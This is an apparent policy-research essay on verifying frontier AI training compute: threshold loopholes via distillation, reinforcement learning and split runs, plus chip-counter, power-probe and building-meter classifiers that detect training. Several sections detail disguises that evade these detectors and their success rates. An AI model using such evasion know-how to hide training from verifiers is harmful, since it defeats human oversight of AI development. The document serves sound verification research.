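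Close partnerships between developers and providers cause a similar problem. Heim and colleagues point to Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and warn that both sides gain from fast progress and so have strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They compare these partnerships to corporations that run their own banks, which financial regulators already have to supervise.

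Executive Order 14110 required both cloud providers and companies that owned their clusters to report the location of any cluster with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed, so the example cluster would have been exempt.

Heim and colleagues also mention a register of chip sales, which could supply an independent count of the chips a company owns. The register would not show how many hours the chips ran, so a verifier would have to assume they ran all year. For 20,000 H100s, the ceiling would be about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times the threshold in California and New York.

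## The objection that hardware readings do not identify a model

A verifier with perfect readings from all four layers would know how many operations the 20,000 chips in the example run performed, how many bytes they moved, how much energy they used and which servers worked together. It still wouldn't know what the finished model can do, what text it was trained on or what the developer wants it for. Governments regulate frontier AI because of what models can do, and sceptics doubt that governments will ever learn this from better meters.

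Computer scientists met a similar problem with virtual machines, simulated computers that run as programs on real ones. In 2001, researchers proposed moving security checks into the software underneath the simulated computer, where an intruder who had taken over that computer could not switch them off. The drawback, which they called the semantic gap, was that software at that level can detect changes to numbered blocks on a disk but has no direct information about files or users. To detect a change to the password file, it must first work out which blocks the file occupies.

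A power meter or network tap has the same advantage and drawback compared with the operator's own software. The researchers could narrow the gap for virtual machines because many operating systems share the same file formats and network protocols. Nobody has a comparable way to infer a model's abilities from operation counts and energy use.

### Critics of compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker concludes that the thresholds governments have chosen are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110.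 She took this as a sign that the order was based on a belief about future models and did little to limit the harms of existing ones.

Thresholds may also give every developer a reason to use less computation, so as to stay below them. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article, points out that start-ups and universities already try to use less because they have little of it, as do most Chinese companies because of export controls.

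*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers rather than individual models. Under such a law, regulators would have less need to know which operations went into which model. Hardware readings could still be useful, because billing records and chip registers are fairly good evidence of how much computing a company does in total.

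Supporters of verification accept part of the criticism. Baker and colleagues write that, whatever the rule, most of the work is identifying the models, data and code so that the verifier can test them. An operation count does not identify any of these.

### Identical readings from different data

Two developers could carry out the example run with the same model design, chips and number of tokens but different data. One trains on general web text, and the other replaces a tenth of that text with virology papers and laboratory protocols. If the model is dense, the chips in both runs multiply matrices of the same shapes in the same order and exchange gradients of the same size, so the operation counts, memory traffic and network records match. Power draw might differ slightly, because the energy of a multiplication depends on the numbers involved, but a verifier could not tell from that difference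 that one model had been trained on virology papers.

The quality of the data matters as well as its subject. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of recipe and collection, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that, at 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

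If the 12-fold gain applied to the example run, a developer could match the result of training with 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 2019 data by using about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP on 2025 data. Only the first run would exceed the EU's threshold. However, the example run is about six million times larger than the largest run in the experiment, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb both poor and good text.

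To find out what data a model was trained on, a verifier needs the data, or at least a hash of it that the developer recorded before training. The verifier also needs evidence that the run used that data, which it might get by repeating parts of the training.

### A model distilled from a stronger one

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut the necessary computation by a factor of up to about ten. It cautions that the experiments behind its estimates were not designed to measure such reductions.

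With a tenfold saving, a student as capable as the example run's model would need 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 10.3 trillion tokens. If the 500-billion-parameter teacher wrote all of that text, generating it would take roughly another 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The student's training run is below the EU's threshold, but training and text generation together exceed it, at about 1.65 × 10^25 FLOP.

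The EU's count includes the generation of unpublished synthetic data, but a verifier who measured only the student's training would see no sign that a model had written the text. The text would take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. If the developer bought it from another company, the chips that generated it might be on another continent.

The verifier would therefore need to know where the text came from, and perhaps to see the teacher's usage records. It could also test the finished student. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It notes that the EU could still use benchmarks and other technical tools to classify the student as having high-impact capabilities. But officials would first have to know the student existed,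 and a reading below the threshold would give them no reason to look for it.

### Reinforcement learning that resembles customer service

Generating answers took four fifths of the computation in the INTELLECT-2 run, but the proportion varies between runs. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every answer, generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations.

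Generation can still take up most of the chips' time because it uses their arithmetic units poorly. If the chips reach 40% of their peak rate during learning and 5% during generation, they spend 73% of their time on generation. That share rises if the developer discards some of the answers.

A verifier who mistook this generation for serving customers could miss a large part of the training run. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5, had almost reached the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

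Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and another 8 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, four fifths of it on generation. The model's total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who left out the generation would count only 9.6 × 10^24 and conclude that the model was just below the EU's threshold.

To avoid this mistake, the verifier has to know what happens to the answers. Frequent deliveries of new weights to the generating chips would be a clue, since a model that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks. Proof would require job logs or data samples showing that the answers went to the chips that update the weights. Even then, a developer could decide months later to train on answers it had generated for customers, and no measurement taken during generation could have revealed that.

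### Several runs that count as one model

The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative computation behind a model, which may come from several runs. Suppose a company's readings show one run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP in January and three of 10^24 FLOP each later in the year. If each later run continued from the previous run's weights, the final model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. But the readings could be identical if the company instead made three separate copies of the January model and specialised them for law, medicine and programming, in which case none of its models took more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

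Pistillo and Villalobos warn that developers could exploit unclear rules about such additions. A company whose model is just below a threshold could keep fine-tuning it. It could also enlarge the model and train it further, which they estimate takes 20 to 76% less computation than starting from scratch.

Laws and policy proposals have treated fine-tuning differently. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training, because fine-tuning of about that size improved a model's performance by a statistically significant 2% or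 so.

The current laws in California and New York count all later fine-tuning. This removes the ambiguity but means a verifier needs the model's complete history. Hashes of the weights at the beginning and end of every run would show which runs belong together. If a developer started from a model it had bought or downloaded, the verifier would also need that model's history from whoever trained it.

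### How well computation predicts ability

These hard cases would matter less if the size of a training run reliably indicated what a model can do. For several years it was a fairly good guide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, which required scarce chips and energy that governments could track. Scaling laws, formulas that relate the resources in a run to the model's prediction error, also gave a rough idea of what each run would produce.

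Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress has become less steady. In November 2026, its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using this loss as a shared safety measure. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, the loss had fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025.

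The analysis compares loss with release dates, not with the size of the runs, so it does not prove that computation has become a worse predictor. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and computing power almost at once. If that is right, part of the improvement came from larger runs, which a verifier could have measured. A regulator who relied on the trend up to 2025 would still have badly underestimated the models of 2026.

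Comparisons between models with similar loss are more informative. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. The article also mentions possible flaws in the data, including a small test set and a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

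The pattern also appears outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose over time about half as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and he considers this omission important when loss is used to set limits. A count of operations can include reinforcement learning, provided the verifier recognises the generated answers as part of training. The count would then reflect some of the difference between o3 and GPT-4o, which their loss does not.

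It would not include the computation that people use on a model after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer than is efficient can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on most of its measures when developers began to use more computation per answer. In the same few months, developers also expanded reinforcement learning and introduced models that reason step by step, so the causes are hard to separate.

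Defenders of compute thresholds do not expect them to measure ability precisely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them one tool among many and think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better, since regulators can use both. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise treat run size as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. This is a good answer to the complaint that computation is an imprecise measure, but it is less convincing for distilled models and for runs whose computation nobody has added together, because these can stay below the threshold and never be examined.

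### What emissions reveal about a model

Hardware readings reveal more about a model than the objection assumes. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites Maia and colleagues, who recovered network architectures from a GPU's magnetic field, as well as newer work. At NDSS 2026, a computer security conference, Xiao and colleagues presented a long-range method of recovering architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Other researchers have used physical signals to recover weights.

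Nuriyev and Kulp found in 2026 that, in mixture-of-experts models, a record of which experts the model selected reveals almost as much as the text it processed. A verifier with such a record could learn something about the training data, which operation counts and energy totals do not show.

An architecture alone would be useful to a verifier because it gives the number of parameters, one of the two inputs to the usual formula for run size. If two sites used the same unusual architecture, that could also support a suspicion that they were training the same model. The architecture would not show what the model had learned, because developers can train the same architecture on very different data. Complete weights would let a verifier run the model and test its abilities directly, but they would also let anyone else who obtained them use the model.

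The size of the remaining semantic gap is therefore partly a choice. A sensor that could identify a model could also help a competitor copy it, and a record of expert selections could expose customers' private conversations. A government would have particular reason to refuse such a sensor if the verifier worked for a rival state. A meter that reports one energy total every 15 minutes is much easier to accept, but it reveals almost nothing about the model.

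O'Gara and colleagues warn that monitoring hardware could expose trade secrets and help governments spy on their citizens. They suggest designing chips that report specific facts, such as the amount of computation or the data used, without disclosing the underlying information. Such hardware might also allow outside auditors to evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides extensively vet the taps and sensors and restrict what these devices can do. These safeguards would have to work before a developer or a state could safely agree to detailed measurements.

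## Can training be told from other work at a single chip?

A verifier can check whether a chip is training a model without identifying the model, so cruder readings might be enough, and they would expose fewer of the developer's secrets. Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether such readings work on individual chips. Rahman and Tajdari read counters that Nvidia's chips already have, and Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cable.

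Both teams recorded chips doing known work and then fitted a random forest to the recordings. A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees, in this case several hundred. Each tree puts a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, and the trees then vote on the answer. Both teams split the decision into two stages, first whether the chip is doing AI work and then, if so, whether that work is training or inference.

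### Nine counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari polled nine NVML counters once a second during 1,404 runs. They used nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200, in machines with up to eight chips. They trained a model in 867 of the runs, ran a finished model in 352, and did other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering, in the remaining 185. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

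Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. Because that ratio alone could not separate training from other work, their classifier relies on how the readings change over time. It divides each run into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and calculates 166 numbers for each window, such as the average and spread of each counter, how regularly the power rises and falls, and whether memory use is still growing. The stage that separates training from inference ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because these depend on the chip and model and an operator could imitate them.

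With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% on ordinary workloads that the researchers had left out when fitting it. When they fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate, although the fitting data probably included many of the same programs running on the other eight. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips, so a verifier would need recordings from a range of similar hardware.

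A false alarm rate of 3.1% is high for continuous monitoring. If all 20,000 chips in the example cluster were serving customers, the classifier would wrongly flag about 610 of them at any moment. The share of flags that are false also depends on how common training is. Training made up 62% of the runs in the experiment, but if only one chip in a hundred were training, about three quarters of the flags would be false. A verifier could wait until the classifier had flagged a chip in many windows, but a legitimate service that always resembles training would still be flagged. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can adjust the threshold, so a regulator looking for secret training could accept more false alarms than a cloud provider would.

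### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises, measured how well these worked, and refitted the classifier with the new examples. A classifier fitted only to undisguised work detected anywhere from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the family. Once the researchers included a family in the fitting, the classifier detected every case of it.

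A real operator might invent a new disguise, so the more informative test fits the classifier to all but one family of disguises and then tries it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier, and the lowest rate for any of these families was 59%. For disguises that spread training over several chips, the rate was at least 99.6%.

In the final round, the researchers used full knowledge of the previous version of the classifier to design disguises that evaded it up to 94% of the time. After refitting, the classifier detected 43% of one family of disguises and 87% of the other, even though that family was new to it. Including both families lowers the overall average to 92.2%. Because the disguises targeted the older version, the results do not show how the refitted classifier would perform against an operator who had studied it.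 Rahman and Tajdari recommend more such rounds to find out whether the classifier keeps getting harder to evade or whether an operator with inside knowledge can always evade it.

The paper attributes the high detection rate on several chips to the classifier learning to recognise the traffic that training sends over NVLink. However, none of the nine counters measures NVLink. The two traffic counters cover only PCIe, the link to the host computer. At most, the classifier could have picked up side effects of NVLink traffic, such as drops in power while chips waited for each other.

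The test may also have been easier because the four multi-chip families are closely related. When the researchers left one out, the classifier had still trained on the ones most like it. Repeating the test with DCGM's NVLink readings would show how much the traffic itself contributes.

### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp used one signal, the current in the cable that powers an H200. Their probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable and picks up the changing magnetic field of the current. It responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 per second, so it cannot measure the average power.

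The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, at about ten million readings per second. Of these, 680 covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each run ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI states, including an idle chip. They then reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which described how its energy was spread over slow and fast fluctuations.

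The classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

Most of the useful information lay in fluctuations below about 20 kilohertz (20,000 cycles per second). When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 per second, accuracy was still 94.6%. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper equipment. A slower probe would probably also reveal less about the model's design.

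The clearest mark of training was the optimiser update at the end of each step. The current fluctuated strongly during the forward and backward passes, but the update left a short, quiet stretch that inference lacked.

All the inference recordings came from chips processing prompts. Gargiulo and Kulp gave each model the same batch size and text length in training and inference, so that only the task differed. Prompt processing is the part of inference that most resembles training, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The experiment did not include token generation, which takes up most of the time in many services.

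They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of these, even when the researchers had not fitted it to that disguise. Under the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that detects the quiet stretch of the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp devised the rule after seeing which disguise their classifier missed, so the 98% does not show how well it would work against a new disguise. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no additional false alarms in their own collection, but it did cause some when they tested it on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

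The disguises cut training throughput by 28 to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At those rates, the 90-day example run would take between 125 and 293 days, or need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time. It would also leave larger traces in billing records and electricity use. Rahman and Tajdari consider such slowdowns unviable at frontier scale. That may be right for a company racing its competitors, but a state with spare chips could accept a run that takes three times as long.

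### A test by an outside researcher

The closest thing to an independent test so far covers only the current probe. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reduced Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings to 200,000 readings per second and refitted the classifier with a slightly different set of 25 numbers. Accuracy fell from 97% to 90.8%. The lower reading rate probably explains only part of the difference, since Gargiulo and Kulp's own version was 94.9% accurate at about 153,000 readings per second.

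Kimpson then applied the refitted classifier to new recordings from the same type of chip, running a much smaller model with 168 million parameters. One version had learned only from undisguised work, and the other also from Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises:

| Recording | Flagged as training, fitted without disguises | Flagged as training, fitted with disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
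| Token generation | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt reading | 2.4% | 100% |
| Disguised training, two runs | 100% | 100% |
| Disguised training, a third run | 0% | 100% |

The result for token generation is encouraging because neither version of the classifier had learned from any examples of it. Fitting the classifier to disguised runs let it catch all of them, but also led it to mistake all the prompt reading for training. That version would be little use on a chip that reads long documents for customers.

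The prompt-reading recordings all came from one run, and Kimpson's equipment filtered the signal differently, which may have contributed to the errors. But Kimpson also made 300 recordings with his own chip and probe, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design. A classifier fitted to those recordings also flagged all the prompt reading when its threshold was set using token generation and idle time. Kimpson's main experiment tests a different method, in which the verifier compares readings with recordings of declared work.

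### Slow counters and a fast probe

The two experiments differ in almost every respect except their overall accuracy:

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Counters on the chip | Coil on the power cable |
| Signals | 9 | 1 |
| Readings per second | 1 per signal | About 10 million |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight chips at once | One Nvidia H200 |
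| Control of the instrument | Operator, unless the hardware prevents tampering | Verifier |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Hardest unseen disguise detected | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule |

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their probe's speed allows detection from much shorter recordings. Yet Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.15% accurate with five-second windows, which contain only 45 readings in total. These readings are too infrequent to show a training step that repeats every second, so the classifier must rely on slower patterns, such as a steady load or a change in memory use. Those patterns were enough for the workloads in the experiment, but a busy public service can also keep a chip under a steady, heavy load. Rahman and Tajdari did not test serving to many users at once, which they list as a gap.

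Speed seems more useful against disguises, because a fast probe can register a single optimiser update among other work. But the bottom row of the table does not prove that the probe is better, because the two teams built their own versions of the hardest disguise and tested them on different models. Gargiulo and Kulp also misquote the other team's average for unseen disguises as 98.2%. The actual figure was 95.2%, or 92.2% including the attacks based on inside knowledge.

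The counters cover a wider range of hardware and need no extra equipment, whereas someone has to fit a probe to each server and protect it. But the counter readings come through software that the operator controls, and Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the operator cannot forge them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what a verifier could do without trusting either the chip or its host computer. It finds that the timing of computations and memory accesses can indicate how heavily a chip is in use, which is a simpler question than whether it is training.

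A verifier could also compare the power the GPU reports with the power the whole computer draws. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 of their workloads on one desktop computer connected to a plug-in power meter. With undisguised AI and scientific work, the whole computer used 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported using. With four families of disguise, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the host processor was working much harder, which the GPU's own counters did not show.

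### Three times the energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect detection to beat evasion in the long run. Because of the backward pass, training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. They argue that an operator can move this energy around but cannot avoid using it without giving up the training.

The argument holds when the model, the number of tokens and the efficiency of the arithmetic are the same, but neither instrument counts tokens. An H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters at 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak can train on about 8,200 tokens per second or read about 24,700 prompt tokens per second. If it draws 600 watts in both cases, a power meter would show no difference, even though training takes 0.073 joules per token and reading takes 0.024, a third as much.

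Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could not measure the energy because it does not register average current. Rahman and Tajdari's counters include power, but the stage of their classifier that separates training from inference does not use the absolute power level. They mention cumulative energy among the features that helped against later disguises. But over a window of fixed length, cumulative energy is the average power multiplied by the time, so it contains no information about tokens.

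Even if a verifier knew the energy per token, a threefold difference would be too small to identify training, because energy per token in inference varies much more than that. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured one model, OLMo 2 7B, in both uses on H100s. Training on 4 trillion tokens took 157 megawatt-hours. They then simulated a service that answered 2,400 prompts, with new prompts arriving at different rates. If each prompt and its answer together had about 450 tokens, the results work out as follows:

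| Use of OLMo 2 7B | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| Answering all prompts at once | 0.06 joules |
| Training | 0.14 joules |
| Answering 8 prompts per second | 0.16 joules |
| Answering 1 prompt per second | 1.2 joules |

Training used about twice as much energy per token as the busiest service, less than a moderately loaded one, and about an eighth as much as a quiet one.

The main reason is the number of users that share each reading of the weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that generating text for 64 users at once instead of one cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47 on an H100. Longer answers also use less energy per generated token, because they spread the energy used to read the prompt over more tokens. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, a small model on an H200 used 7.46 joules per generated token for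 answers of 10 tokens and 0.72 for answers of 512. Energy per token can also change during a job, since fewer users share each step as the shorter requests finish (*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026).

A chip's power draw is a better clue to training than the energy argument suggests, because memory speed often limits token generation and the chip then draws less power than in training. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports 147 to 292 watts during most token generation on an H200 rated at 700 watts. But some models came close to 700 watts when they generated long answers for many users at once. High power can therefore come from either training or a well-run service that keeps the chip busy.

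The threefold ratio would be more useful if the verifier could count the tokens independently, for example with a tap on the data leaving the building. A chip that spent part of its time on hidden training would serve fewer tokens than expected from its energy use.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the chips that train the model can draw less power than the chips that generate answers, which reverses the usual pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. In the reinforcement learning stage for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, one group of H100s generated answers and another updated the weights. The generating chips drew about 600 watts each, while the updating chips drew 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for answers.

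A classifier that associated high power with training would mislabel both groups of chips. Even a perfect classifier would label the generating chips as inference, because that is what they are doing. Morrison, Smith and Strubell call generation functionally identical to serving a model at large scale. It accounted for 87% of the energy used in the training stages specific to the reasoning model.

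Neither experiment included reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's undisguised training runs all used conventional methods, and Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings each contained at least one complete optimiser update. In the Olmo 3 run, generating the answers took about eight times as long as the training step that used them, so a five-second recording of a chip that performs the updates could easily show only the wait for answers.

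### Tests that would settle the question

The most important addition would be tests with larger models on larger clusters. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, but on no more than eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Training steps can take longer in a large run. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 chips, a step lasts about eight seconds, so a five-second recording would miss the optimiser update more than a third of the time.

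The update itself may also be much shorter. If every server in that example updates its own full copy of the model, the update takes each chip about 70 milliseconds. Many developers instead divide this work among all the chips, which would cut the time to about one millisecond. But chips in large clusters regularly wait for each other, and those pauses could make training just as easy to recognize. Only recordings from such clusters can show which effect is stronger.

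Both experiments used only Nvidia chips. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and the accelerators from AMD and Huawei have different counters and power supplies. Rahman and Tajdari's success on unfamiliar Nvidia chips is encouraging, but their results were weak when they moved from consumer to data-centre chips, so a classifier can fail even between chips from the same manufacturer.

Tests also need more realistic inference, including long prompts, answers generated for reinforcement learning, and busy services with thousands of users. Cloud providers could supply recordings of this work from their own fleets. Researchers could then measure false alarms on ordinary commercial work, which neither experiment has done.

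Finally, different people should design the disguises and the classifier. Both teams designed both, and neither tested its final classifier against an outside opponent. Rahman and Tajdari have published their workloads and invited others to defeat the classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp have released all 1,610 of their recordings. A convincing trial would fix the classifier and its threshold in advance, give an independent team time and chips to evade it, and report missed training, false alarms and lost throughput together.

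## Can a building's power meter reveal a training run?

A verifier could put one meter on the building's electricity supply instead of fitting and guarding a probe in every server, but that meter would measure only the combined load of everything on the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests in simulation whether such a meter could detect a large training run at a site whose operator has declared only inference.

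### Why training makes the load rise and fall

The chips in a synchronised run pause together to exchange gradients, so the building's load falls and rises about once a second, by as much as 13 MW in the example cluster. Most data centres have a much steadier load because they run many independent tasks whose fluctuations average out (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026, *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*).

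A regular cycle is easiest to find in a spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A cycle that repeats once a second appears as a narrow peak, called a line, at one hertz (Hz).

Inference also has a cycle, with one step for each token the model generates. But a serving system adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the steps vary in length and workload. Copies of the model also run without waiting for each other. If 100 copies fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation is only about ten times that of one copy, whereas 100 synchronised groups would produce a swing 100 times as large as one group's. Inference therefore spreads its variation over many frequencies and leaves no distinct line. This matches a data-centre industry report, Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), which describes repeated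 power fluctuations across whole facilities during training and no similar pattern during inference.

The frequency of the line from a training run changes during the run. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one faulty component slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheated chips, busy host processors and congested links reduced training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift the speed by another 1 to 2%. These longer changes in speed move the line, while small random differences between steps only widen it.

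### Tracking a moving line

To follow the line, Kimpson and colleagues use a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and that physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It processes five minutes of meter readings in four steps:

1. Cut the readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which gives 23 frequency bands.
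3. Calculate the brightness of each band, which is the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power of all the bands in that frame.
4. Choose one band in every frame so that the resulting path is as bright as possible, with a penalty whenever the path moves to a different band.

The score of the best path is

V = (B − λ × J) / n,

where B is the total brightness along the path, J the total number of bands it moves, n the number of frames, and λ the penalty per band, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. There are 23^36 possible paths, but a standard technique called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

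For example, a line with five times the median power has a brightness of 1.6. If it stays in one band for all five minutes, the score is also 1.6. If it moves by one band in half of the frames, the score drops to about 1.1. The tracker reports training when the score exceeds roughly 0.91, a threshold that simulated inference exceeds in 1% of windows. Inference never scores zero, because the tracker always finds some path through the noise, and in one example inference scored 0.73.

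The penalty distinguishes a drifting line from random bright spots. Without it, the path could jump to the brightest band in every frame, and even pure noise would get a high score.

A simpler test looks for the tallest peak at a fixed frequency, using segments of about 51 seconds. It detected 98% of training windows when the cadence did not drift, 59% when it drifted by 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. The rate fell because drift spread the signal's power over many frequencies, leaving no tall peak. The tracker detected every window at all three levels of drift.

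A drift with a standard deviation of 0.4 Hz is large. A run with an average cadence of 0.9 Hz would spend about a third of its time below 0.5 Hz or above 1.3 Hz. A drift of 0.1 Hz is probably closer to ordinary operation, and the fixed-frequency test still missed four in ten windows at that level.

### Detection rates

In the simulated site, one large workload gets 90% of the peak computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Kimpson and colleagues compared windows when the large workload was training with windows when it was running inference. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected at least 96% of the training windows, even at the most extreme drift they tried (1.5 Hz).

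The paper also tests a benchmark detector that uses the average spectrum of both kinds of site, which no real verifier would know. It detected every window, so the tracker already uses nearly all the information in the simulated readings. Each rate comes from 200 windows of each kind, so the 1% false-alarm rate represents only two false alarms.

### The minimum meter

The tracker detects at least 90% of training windows only if the meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. With 20 readings a second, each averaged over a full second, the rate was 32%, because the averaging cancels a cycle that lasts exactly one second. The equipment between the chips and the meter also must not suppress fluctuations near the cadence too strongly.

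Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast fluctuations. At that rate, a 1.3 Hz cycle appears as a false line at 0.7 Hz, which the tracker can use just as well because it does not need the true frequency. But many meters filter out fast fluctuations to prevent such false lines, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

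Most existing power records are much too slow:

| Meter | Readings | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility billing meter | One total every 15 to 60 minutes | No |
| Control-room telemetry (SCADA) | One every 1 to 5 seconds | No |
| Meta's rack power supplies | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | No |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 to 120 per second | Yes |

Grid operators routinely monitor their equipment through a system called SCADA. Phasor measurement units are faster, and estimate the size and timing of the voltage and current waves. Most transmission utilities already use them, and Chatterjee and colleagues report that two decades of field use have confirmed their accuracy for oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz. The tracker's search band falls within this range, so a utility with one of these units on a data centre's supply line may already have suitable readings. Nobody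 has published a test of the tracker on such readings.

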